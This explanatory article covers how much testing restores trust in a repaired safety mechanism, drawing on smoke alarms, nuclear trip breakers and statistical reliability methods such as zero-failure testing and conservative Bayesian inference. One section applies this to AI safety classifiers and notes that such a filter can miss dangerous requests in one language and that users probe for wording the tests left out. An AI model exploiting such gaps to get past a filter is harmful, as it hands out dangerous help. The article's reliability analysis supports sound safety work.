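# Re-verifying safety mechanisms after an unexpected fault: how much testing restores trust

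## What must be shown before a safety mechanism is trusted again?

A safety mechanism is equipment, software or a procedure meant to prevent or limit harm when something else goes wrong. In many nuclear plants, reactor trip breakers cut the power that holds the control rods above the core, so that the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. An emergency shutdown valve closes a pipeline when the pressure leaves its safe range. A filter on an AI model blocks requests for dangerous help. Such mechanisms can go months or years without having to act, and now and then one is found to be broken or contaminated. Engineers then repair it and have to decide whether people may rely on it again. Re-verification is the inspection, testing and analysis that goes into that decision. A home smoke alarm raises most of the same problems on a small scale.

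### Faults that nobody notices

A hidden fault shows only when someone tests the mechanism or when the mechanism has to act. A smoke alarm with a flat battery, for example, looks just like one with a good battery, and both are silent when there is no fire. The owner of a broken refrigerator, by contrast, finds out within a day because the food gets warm. Many smoke alarms chirp as the battery runs low, but the chirping stops when the battery is empty, and it does not warn of a blocked sensor.

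Undetected alarm faults are common in homes. Between 2019 and 2024, interviewers working for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) went door to door and tested 1,314 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms in 985 households. According to CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), 16% of the households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one that did not. Of the alarms tested, 13% worked only after attention to the battery, and another 9% did not work whatever the interviewers tried. A third of households with smoke alarms never test them. Only about 7% of contact attempts led to an interview, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

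A demand is an occasion, real or simulated, on which the safety mechanism has to act. A kitchen fire is a real demand on a smoke alarm, and a puff of test smoke is a simulated one. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the mechanism does not act correctly when a demand arrives. The National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, reported in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them and battery-powered alarms in 81%. The PFD is therefore roughly 6% for hardwired alarms and 19% for battery-powered ones. Power problems were the most common reason for failure. According to *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*, a Safety+Health magazine report on fires from 2012 to 2016, batteries were missing or disconnected in 43% of the cases with a malfunctioning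 alarm.

These figures are averages over many homes. An alarm with no battery has a PFD of 100% until somebody puts one in, while an alarm with a fresh battery may have a PFD well under 19%. The average is the right number for someone who knows nothing about a particular alarm, but not after they have checked its battery.

An operability test checks whether a mechanism performs its specified function, either on a schedule or after a repair. The nuclear industry calls the scheduled version a surveillance test, and the process industry calls it a proof test. How much the test reveals depends on how much of the function it exercises. Hammerberg (2022), in *Tried and Tested*, distinguishes three tests for fire alarm detectors. A functional test checks that the circuits report to the control unit, a smoke entry test checks that smoke sets off the detector, and a sensitivity test checks that the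 detector responds within its rated range. A detector could pass the functional test for years while its sensitivity drifted out of range.

Common-cause failure, the last of the basic terms, is the failure of several units from one shared cause. If two battery-powered alarms each failed in 19% of fires, independently of one another, both would fail in about 3.6% (0.19 × 0.19). That calculation does not hold when the failures share a cause. In March 2018 the manufacturer Kidde recalled about 452,000 alarms in the United States, according to CPSC's *Fire or Smoke Alarms*. CPSC's *Kidde Recalls Dual Sensor Smoke Alarms Due to Risk of Failure* explained that a yellow cap left on during manufacture could cover one of an alarm's two smoke sensors. Kidde had received a single report of a cap still in place, so most of the alarms may well have been sound. But a household that bought two from the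 same bad batch could not count on the second as a backup for the first. Owners had to take the alarm down and look through the opening in its side for something yellow, since pressing a test button sends no smoke past the sensor.

### Three questions after a repair

Suppose the owner of a silent alarm changes the battery, presses the button and hears the horn. The owner has learned something, but how much depends on the question:

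- Did anyone find the cause of the fault and remove it?
- Did the repair do new damage?
- Is the mechanism as a whole reliable enough for its job?

The US Department of Energy included a similar list in its guide on testing after maintenance, DOE (1996), which it cancelled in 2001 after a routine review. The test was to confirm that the original deficiency was gone, that no new one had appeared, and that the equipment was ready to return to service. Being ready on the day of the test does not establish that the equipment will be reliable enough on future demands, a claim that needs a number. Lochbaum (2014), in *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing*, points to two separate quality criteria in US nuclear law. One requires operators to identify and correct defective equipment promptly, and the other requires initial and periodic demonstrations that equipment can do its safety job.

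A single test can be very strong evidence that the cause has been fixed. If the old fault would have silenced the alarm every time, hearing the horn once almost proves that the fault is gone. The same is often true of software. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a program that failed on a particular input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault, so rerunning that input is a strong test. But some failures depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing, and a pass may mean only that those conditions were absent. A pass may also mislead if a corroded contact silenced the alarm, because pressing a new battery into place may restore the connection for only a month. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore recommends more than testing. Under *SSG-74*, its 2022 guide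 to maintenance and testing at nuclear plants, operators should also record which component failed, how and why it failed, and what they did about it.

New damage is harder to exclude, because a test finds damage only in the functions it exercises. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), in force since July 2026, tells inspectors to look for work that a post-maintenance test may not challenge but that could cause trouble later, such as badly tightened bolts or electrical connections, debris in the system, or pipe heating that nobody switched back on. Inspectors should also check that the test covers every safety function the work could have affected, under demanding conditions where practical. For instance, a cooling system that has to work over a wide range of pressures should be tested at the highest reasonable pressure.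 They should also ask whether any work disabled a function after the test. The agency's reason, given in an earlier pilot version, NRC's *Post-Maintenance and Surveillance Testing* (2003), is that poor maintenance that nobody detects before the equipment returns to service can add a good deal of unidentified risk.

Littlewood argues that the harm from a bad software fix has no upper limit, since a patch for a rare failure can introduce a frequent one, and the program's record from before the patch contains no information about whether it did. The conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only failure-free operation since the last fix.

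A single passed test is weakest as evidence of reliability. An alarm with a PFD of 6% passes one test 94% of the time, and an alarm with a PFD of 19% passes 81% of the time. Someone who initially thinks an alarm is equally likely to be either one should, after one pass, raise the probability that it is the better alarm from 50% to only about 54%. One pass is therefore mainly evidence that the old fault has gone and that the repair broke nothing obvious. NRC's method of counting tests of emergency turbine generators fits this reasoning. NRC's *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2021) counts the successful test that returns a generator to service as one demand in the generator's reliability record, and does not count exploratory tests during the repair. A fault that staff discover while the generator is idle counts as a demand and a failure if it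 would have stopped the generator from starting or carrying its load.

### What an unexpected fault reveals beyond itself

We expect a ten-year-old battery to die, but an alarm that fails two months after purchase is a surprise, and its failure is evidence about more than that one alarm.

Part of the answer concerns the earlier tests, all of which the alarm may have passed. The fault may have arisen after the last test, in which case the old results were correct when the owner got them. It may also have been there all along without the tests being able to detect it, in which case even a hundred passes were no evidence about this fault. Working out which happened is often the most useful thing an investigation can do. The NRC warns that tests can miss faults because of what it calls unacceptable preconditioning, in which somebody alters the equipment before or during a test so that it passes.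 For example, if somebody works a stiff valve loose before timing it, the test doesn't record the condition the valve would have been in during an emergency. Faulty measuring instruments can also hide problems, including in systems nobody had suspected. When an instrument fails its calibration check, inspectors should see whether the plant has traced the tests that relied on it and compared the calibration error with each result.

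The assumed failure rate may be wrong too. If a mechanism really had a PFD of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing any failure in its first twenty demands would be about 2%. A failure that early could be bad luck, but an optimistic estimate is often the better explanation, and repairing the fault that caused the failure does not correct the estimate. Littlewood cites an analysis of large IBM systems in which about a third of the software faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault improves the program very little, and many more may remain.

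A perfect test result on the repaired unit is no evidence about other units like it, which may have the same fault. The Kidde recall covered every alarm of two models made over thirteen months, since any of them could have left the factory with its cap on. Maintenance crews can also spread a fault by repeating one mistake on several machines. IAEA singles out human errors that disable several "trains" at once, meaning parallel systems that can each do the job alone. It advises plants to work on trains at different times, so that staff can study the results from one before they touch the next. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two trip breakers failed together in 1983, although either one could have shut down the reactor alone. Writing separate versions of a program does not reliably prevent shared failures in software. Littlewood reports experiments in which such versions failed on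 the same inputs more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

### The same decision for an AI safety layer

AI developers face this decision with AI safety layers, which are components or trained behaviours that block, detect or limit harmful actions of an AI system. A common example is a classifier that reads each request to a chatbot and stops those it scores as dangerous, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. Here a demand is a dangerous request, and the PFD is the share of dangerous requests that get through. The classifier might miss nearly all of these requests in one language, and the fault could stay hidden because a missed request gets an ordinary-looking answer and sets off no alarm. The repair is often retraining, which can change the scores of requests that had nothing to do with the fault, so Littlewood's case for treating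 repaired software as new seems at least as strong here. Testing is much faster than at a power plant, since a developer can run thousands of requests in a day, but choosing the tests is difficult. Test results predict reliability in use only if the tests are a fair sample of real demands, and people who want dangerous help search for wording that the tests left out.

### What the number of tests depends on

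The number of tests needed to restore trust in a safety mechanism depends on the reliability claimed, the confidence wanted in that claim, and what investigators know about the cause of the fault.

The first two can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. By Littlewood's figures, a system must meet about 4,600 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no worse than 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 to give the same confidence for 1 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the 1 in 1,000 target would take about 3,000 demands. For some new types of emergency power source, NRC asks for at least 95% reliability at 95% confidence, a much more modest claim that 59 tests without a failure would support.

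Knowing the cause of a fault helps determine which earlier evidence still counts. If the owner of the silent alarm finds a flat battery and nothing else wrong, they have little reason to discard what years of experience with that model have shown about its sensor and horn. If nobody can explain why the alarm failed, the fault may still be there, and the old record comes from a device that was failing in some way its tests did not catch. Most real cases fall between these two, and engineers disagree about how much of the old record to keep. Even a long run of new tests may not settle the question. At the Sizewell B reactor in England, assessors of the protection software had results from intensive testing, but the tests were not representative of real demands and gave no direct reliability figure. After weighing all the evidence, the experts accepted a probability of failure on demand (PFD)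 of 1 in 1,000 instead of the 1 in 10,000 originally required.

Physical equipment also limits how much testing is practical. The IAEA cautions that too much testing can wear out equipment that normally stands idle, and that each test is another chance to restore it incorrectly. Starting a diesel generator 4,600 times to clear one repair is impractical. When the full number of tests can't be run, the case for trusting the mechanism has to rest more on knowing what went wrong.

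## How many tests without a failure support a given reliability?

The same calculation gives both 59 tests for 95% reliability and about 4,600 for a PFD of 1 in 1,000. If a repaired alarm has a PFD of p, it handles any single test correctly with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, the alarm passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An alarm with a PFD of 5% therefore has a 90% chance of passing two tests in a row, a 60% chance of passing ten and a 4.8% chance of passing 59.

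An alarm with a PFD of 5% or more would therefore seldom get through 59 tests in a failure-free run, which is a series of consecutive tests with no failure. If the alarm does pass all 59, its owner can be 95% confident that the PFD is below 5%. In general, confidence C that the PFD is below p takes enough tests to bring (1 − p)^n down to 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure formula, with any fraction rounded up:

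n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| To show a PFD below | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the allowed failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many tests without a failure, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

The formula can also be solved for PFD. After n passes, the upper confidence bound, the highest PFD still compatible with the results, is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). Medical researchers use the same expression for side effects that no patient in a small trial has suffered, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This shortcut is called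 the rule of three, and it gives a bound of about 1% after 300 passes. It is a little pessimistic for short runs. After ten passes it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

### How often a poor mechanism passes

A mechanism with a PFD of 10% has a 48% chance of passing seven tests in a row, and one with a PFD of 20% has a 21% chance. At 95% confidence, seven passes rule out only PFDs above about 35%.

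Longer tests catch more poor mechanisms but also reject many good ones. For example, 59 tests without a failure are meant to show a PFD of 5% or less, but a mechanism with a PFD of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance, it needs a PFD of about 0.09%. Engineers planning such a test should expect a fair chance of a failure even if the repair was sound, and should decide beforehand how they will respond.

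In the classical sense, 95% confidence means that software with a PFD worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean that this particular mechanism has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the mechanism was to be good before testing.

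Suppose a repair leaves a mechanism with a PFD of either 0.1% or 10%, and the mechanism then passes seven tests. If one repair in ten leaves a PFD of 10%, the seven passes lower the chance that this one did from 10% to about 5%. If half of all repairs do, the chance falls from 50% to about 33%. Few people would want to rely on the mechanism in the second case, even though the test results are the same.

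### Using what is already known

In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor assigns a probability to each range of possible PFDs before the test (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, with every PFD from 0 to 100% equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the PFD is below b after n passes is 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1). This matches the classical calculation for n + 1 passes, so 58 passes are enough where the table has 59, and 4,602 where it has 4,603. The probability that the mechanism handles the next demand is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 98.4% after 59 passes.

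A uniform prior gives a mechanism an even chance of failing on more than half of all demands, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a PFD below 0.1%. Few engineers would believe that of a trip breaker of proven design after they had found and corrected its fault. If they can justify a more favorable prior, they need fewer tests. But nobody can justify the whole shape of a prior, and an optimistic one can produce an optimistic answer without anyone noticing.

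Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), a method that researchers have developed since 2011, deals with this by asking for much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance 90% confidence that the PFD meets some engineering goal. The method then searches all the priors that agree with the statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic theorem. In the worst case, a good mechanism only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the requirement, because that pair is the hardest to tell apart by testing. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, ε the goal and b the required PFD, the odds that the mechanism meets the requirement after n passes are at least

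θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]^n

If the required PFD is 1% and the goal is 0.1%, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal needs 83 passes to be 95% confident in the requirement, compared with 299 by the zero-failure formula. The number rises to 204 for an assessor who starts at 75% and to 326 for one who starts at 50%, so a weak prior belief saves nothing here. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests, so much depends on the quality of the evidence behind θ. In an example from the same paper, the assessor of a safety-critical system is 75% confident beforehand that its PFD is no worse than 1 in 100,000 and has to show that it is no worse than 1 in 10,000. This takes about 20,500 passes with the prior and nearly 30,000 without it.

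The method can also show how much a result depends on the shape of an ordinary prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, began with a uniform prior, under which 4,602 failure-free demands give 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. They then kept only the prior's probabilities that the PFD is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior with those three probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's shape within the three ranges, for which an assessor may have no evidence.

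Much of the recent work concerns self-driving cars, for which testing alone is far too slow. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for cars whose design gives strong grounds to expect safety before they reach the road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies CBI to a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion decisions. About 840 million correct decisions in a row would then give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Without the prior, it would take 3 billion. Whether the records can distinguish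 missed dangers from false alarms makes no difference until the monitor makes an error, but after a single error it can change the amount of further testing needed by orders of magnitude.

### Systems that run all the time

Some safety mechanisms, such as a controller that keeps a process within limits, work continuously, so engineers count failure-free hours instead of demands. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a system with a mean time to failure of M hours survives T hours with probability e^(−T/M). Setting this equal to 1 − C, as before, gives T = 3.0 × M for 95% confidence and 4.6 × M for 99%. In Littlewood's example, showing a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours, a little over a year, at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free hours. A system whose mean time to failure is exactly 10,000 hours has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure.

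IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and includes a table of the failure-free experience that would support each one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table. SIL 2 covers probabilities of failure on demand from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100. For this level, the table lists 3,000 failure-free demands, enough to support the stricter figure of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For a continuously operating system at the same level, it lists 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years for one unit.

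Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but the evidence covers only the length of each run. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies run for one hour each provide no evidence about the second hour. A slow memory leak, for example, could stop every copy on the second day.

### What the calculation takes for granted

These numbers assume that the tests are independent, the test demands resemble real ones, somebody judges each result correctly, and the mechanism stays the same throughout. They also apply only to the unit tested, so a group of units that might share a fault needs a separate argument.

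A valve that sticks in cold weather, on one day in ten, and works on all other days has a PFD of 10%. If a crew tests it on seven days picked at random and far apart, the valve passes all seven tests 48% of the time. If the crew runs all seven tests on one afternoon, the valve passes them all 90% of the time, and it would pass seven hundred tests that afternoon just as often. Salako and Zhao make the same point about software. When test outcomes are perfectly correlated, a system with a PFD just above 1 in 10,000 has an almost 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

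Usually nobody knows whether the tests are correlated. Salako and Zhao therefore considered assessors who thought independence likely but gave a 5% probability to positive correlation, in which successes tend to follow successes. The worst-case confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaked and fell towards zero, even though every test was a pass. A very long perfect run can occur because something is wrong with the testing, for example if the tests are too easy or a checking program overlooks failures, and a sceptic has to take that possibility more seriously as the run gets longer.

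The fall does not happen if the mechanism is simple enough that it may contain no faults, because a perfect run is then what one would expect. But doubt about the tests can still limit confidence. For an assessor with 70% prior confidence that the software is free of faults and 5% doubt about the tests' independence, the formula in Salako and Zhao's second paper gives a ceiling of about 93%, so in the worst case no number of passes would bring them to 95%. Examining the tests would be more useful than running more of them, for example by feeding in a known failure to see whether anybody notices.

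Unrepresentative demands cause a similar problem. Suppose a fifth of real fires smoulder, and an alarm misses half of those but detects every flaming fire. Its PFD is 10%, yet it will pass every test that uses smoke from flaming fires. Software assessors therefore try to draw test cases from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

For physical equipment, tests under harsher conditions can safely replace tests under normal ones, because a valve that closes against the highest pressure will usually close against a lower one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this reasoning mostly fails for software, which has no clear scale of stress and can fail on one input while handling very similar inputs correctly. For the same reason, we can't assume that a small difference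 between test conditions and actual use calls for only a small reduction in confidence. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change in conditions from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

Mistakes in judging results are easier to quantify. If the people or programs checking the results detect only half of the failures, a mechanism with a PFD of 10% looks like one with a PFD of 5%, so 59 apparent passes support a bound of about 10%. Drug trials have the same weakness. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that before applying the rule of three to a report of no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

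Daniels and Tudor criticize the last assumption, that the mechanism does not change, most strongly. They describe a program with a counter that causes a wrong output when it returns to zero after 65,535. The program runs correctly 65,535 times, which by the rule of three would put its PFD below about 1 in 22,000, but it is certain to fail on the next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

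Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models deserve no confidence. A fair sample of operating conditions would have included high counter values and leap days, but testers can draw such a sample only if they know that counters and dates matter, and the faults that remain late in testing tend to be the ones nobody thought of. The formula seems safest for simple mechanisms that return to the same state after each demand, and weakest for complex programs that carry information from one run to the next.

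Deliberate changes also break the assumption. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant software updates or changes of operating environment, and they count further training of a classifier or a new decision threshold as an update. Thirty passes before such a change and 29 after it can be counted as 59 only if someone can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

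### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini discuss an aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. They estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds. But by the zero-failure formula, showing that a system meets it with 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running one system.

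Their own argument is Bayesian. They calculate that, for an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. The chance of doubling the failure-free record is therefore only 50:50, however long the record is. For example, a system has an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing only if it has already run for a billion.

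A strong prior belief can make up for limited testing, but nearly all of the final confidence may then come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that had run for 1,000 hours without failure, where the assessor wanted to claim a 50% chance that it would run for a million more. To reach that figure, the assessor had to believe before the test that the chance was already 46% in one example and 49.9% in another.

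That belief would need evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini find the usual sources too weak. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the rule used earlier for passed tests gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will fail. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, and that description may be wrong about the real world. Adding such evidence to a long test does raise confidence, and the Bayesian calculation shows by how much, but they expect only a modest improvement.

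Extremely reliable systems can exist, but it is hard to know in advance that a system is one of them. Littlewood notes that the service records of civil aircraft have borne out claims made for them before they flew. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, sets no numerical failure rate for software and relies on disciplined development and checking, which is closer to Daniels and Tudor's view. Littlewood and Strigini objected to an earlier edition, arguing that good practice gives far less assurance than systems requiring extreme reliability need.

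Littlewood himself later gave the most developed reply, working with the computer scientist John Rushby. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can prevent the accident. Channel A is complex, and engineers measure its PFD by testing. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults, and engineers estimate the probability that it contains one from proofs and analysis. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that if B contains a fault, it fails every time A does. The chance that both fail on a demand is then no more than A's PFD multiplied by the probability that B contains a fault. Multiplying the PFDs of two ordinary programs is unsafe because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. Difficult inputs don't create the same dependence here, because whether B contains a fault does not vary from one input to the next.

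Both channels can still share a fault, for example if people misunderstand what the system is supposed to do and build both to the same mistaken requirement. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter that works through the method, therefore adds a term for common causes. It assumes a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 1,000 for channel A, a 1 in 1,000 probability that channel B is imperfect, and a 1 in 100,000 probability that a common cause defeats both. It says this last figure is the lowest that British nuclear assessors may claim. Multiplying the first two figures and adding the third gives a combined PFD of about 1.1 in 100,000. With a uniform prior, it takes roughly 1,000 tests without a failure to bring channel A's expected PFD to 1 in 1,000, and about 91,000 to show the combined figure by testing alone.

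This is a large saving, but about ten elevenths of the final figure comes from the common-cause term. That term rests on judgement, and further testing of channel A would hardly change it. The result is also far from one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design plants that divide the safety function among separate mechanisms, so that no software needs to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume a PFD better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Supporting a claim at that limit with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible for software in a simulator.

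## After a failure and a repair, should the next test be longer?

A test of several thousand demands will sometimes end in a failure, and the zero-failure formula doesn't cover what to do next. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe how this question arose for software that was to shut down a nuclear reactor. Separately from the licensing process, the plant's owner had offered to show that the software's PFD was no worse than 1 in 1,000. A simulator would send it 5,000 sets of sensor readings resembling real emergencies, and it had to respond correctly to every one. About 4,600 would have been enough for 99% confidence. The target was modest because the plant had other defences, including a simple secondary shutdown system that used no software.

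If the software failed on any demand, the company would have to find and remove the fault, since no regulator would accept a protection system with a known fault. The regulator proposed then repeating the same test on the repaired software from the beginning. This seemed conservative because it ignored the demands the software had handled before the failure.

But it also ignored the failure. An early failure may indicate poor development work or an overcomplicated design, and fixing one fault doesn't remove those problems. Repeating the same test also gives poor software more chances to pass. A program with a PFD of 1 in 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a failure, but if the test is repeated enough times, the program will eventually pass without getting any better. Littlewood and Wright thought that the failure might still be some evidence against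 the new software even if the company scrapped the old software and started again, because the same team would be attempting the same difficult problem.

### Counting the failure against the software

Their first rule keeps the original requirement, 99% confidence that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000, and works out how many demands it takes when one of them has failed. With a uniform prior, the confidence that the PFD is below b after N demands and one failure is

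1 − (1 − b)^(N+1) − (N + 1) × b × (1 − b)^N

The first two terms give the confidence that a perfect run of N demands would support, and the last term is the reduction for the failure. With b at 0.001, confidence reaches 99% at 6,635 demands, compared with 4,602 for a perfect run. The classical calculation requires one more demand in each case.

The formula contains only the total number of demands, so the required total is the same wherever the failure occurs. Software that fails on demand 1 has to handle another 6,634 without a failure, compared with 5,635 after a failure on demand 1,000 and 2,033 after a failure on demand 4,602, the last of the first test. The next test is longer than the first if the failure comes before demand 2,033 and shorter if it comes later.

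Each further failure raises the total number of demands required, to 8,402 for two failures and 10,041 for three. Suppose the first failure comes on demand 1,200. The software then needs another 5,435 demands (6,635 − 1,200); the paper's figure of 5,335 is a mistake. If the software fails again 2,500 demands into the second test, it has completed 3,700 demands and needs another 4,702 (8,402 − 3,700).

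At the reactor, it was convenient to run the demands in batches, for example with all the pipe breaks of one kind together. The position of a failure in such a sequence means nothing, so the testers would have to finish all 4,602 demands before applying the rule. If they found one failure, they would then run a second test of 2,033 demands.

### Predicting failure-free operation

The short test after a late failure was one of Littlewood and Wright's objections to their own first rule, but they had a more basic one. Being 99% confident that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and it could then be anything up to 100%. The plant's owner therefore can't use the bound to calculate how likely the system is to get through a year without failing. Littlewood and Wright thought people would be tempted to treat the PFD as if it were 1 in 1,000, which they called dangerously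 misleading.

Their second rule sets a required probability that the next m demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, this probability is (N + 1)/(N + 1 + m) after N demands without a failure. After N demands with one failure, it is

N(N + 1) / [(N + m)(N + m + 1)]

To compare the two rules, they chose goals that 4,602 demands without a failure would just meet. The least strict was a 99% chance that the next 46 demands would all succeed. After one failure, meeting that goal takes 9,229 demands in total, so even software that fails on the last demand of its first test needs another 4,627, which is 25 more than in the first test.

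| First failure on demand | Further demands if the same test is repeated | Under the first rule | Under the second rule (next 46 demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The rule is stricter when the goal covers more future demands. If the goal covers the next 1,000 demands, a failure on demand 4,602 leads to a second test of 5,079 demands. Littlewood and Wright prove that the next test is always longer than the first if the goal covers more than one future demand.

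The chance of failure on the next demand shows why. After j failures in N demands, it is (j + 1)/(N + 2). A first failure doubles the numerator, so it takes about twice as many demands to bring the chance back to where it was. The first rule does not require enough demands to do this. Software that passes its first test has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of failing the next demand. Under the first rule, that chance is about 1 in 3,300 for software that passes after one failure and about 1 in 1,900 after nine, though all three meet the same 99% bound. For a safety mechanism, this is a strong reason to prefer the second rule, as Littlewood and Wright do.

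The numbers for both rules depend on the uniform prior, which Littlewood and Wright use for an assessor who knows nothing about the software beforehand. They advise anyone who has evidence to choose a prior that reflects it.

### Whether to give credit for the fix

Both rules assume that the repair left the PFD unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair worked, but Littlewood and Wright defend the assumption. They argue that nobody knows how much of the PFD came from the fault. The fault may have contributed very little, as in the IBM systems.

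The assumption is too optimistic if the repair introduced a new fault, which could raise the PFD by any amount. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model does not allow for this possibility, which was also the regulator's reason for wanting to start afresh. If the repair instead left the old fault in place, engineers would probably notice, because they would rerun the demand that had failed.

An assessor who shares both worries could count the failure but not the successes before it. This treats every failure as if it had come on the first demand, so the next test would always take 6,634 demands under the first rule or 9,228 under the second. The policy adds a lot of testing after a late failure, but it is reasonable because the failure is evidence about the team and the design, which the repair did not change, while the earlier successes came from the program as it was before the repair.

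Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, discard both. They treat the repaired version as a different product and start its count from zero. Developers who find a failure can leave the program alone and run a longer test, or fix it and start again. To show a PFD below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the unchanged program needs 4,742 tests in total, and the repaired version needs 2,995 new ones.

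*An optimal statistical testing policy for software reliability demonstration of safety-critical systems*, by Tal, Bendell and McCollin, calculates which option gives the better chance of passing before a deadline. In one example, the software fails about once in 3,000 hours, and the schedule allows 600 hours for each fix and 5,000 hours for the whole process. Each version has about a 37% chance of passing its test without a failure, and there is time for at most three new versions.

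They assume that the failure rate hardly changes from one version to the next, so testing a new version is little more than retesting the same software. A program with a PFD of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing one such test. Over four full tests, its chance of passing at least one is about 19%, so the 95% confidence no longer applies to the process as a whole.

### Models in which repairs improve the software

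Reliability-growth models do allow for improvement from repairs. They predict future reliability from the failures seen so far, which usually become less frequent as engineers remove faults. Bishop and Bloomfield observe in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* that these models tend to work over short periods but predict poorly over periods much longer than the software has already run.

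They propose a worst-case bound instead. A fault that causes λ failures per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of going unnoticed for t hours, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λt). Frequent faults contribute little because somebody has probably found and fixed them, and rare faults contribute little because they are rare. The largest contribution comes from a fault with λ = 1/t, and it equals 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.72. If the program started with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours of use is therefore at most

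N / (e × t)

For example, if a program started with ten faults and has run for 10,000 hours, its expected failure rate is at most about one failure per 2,700 hours. This bound does not depend on how many times the program failed during those hours. In Littlewood and Wright's model every failure lowers confidence in the software, but here a successful repair cancels that effect, unless there are so many failures that the estimate of N, the initial number of faults, must have been too low.

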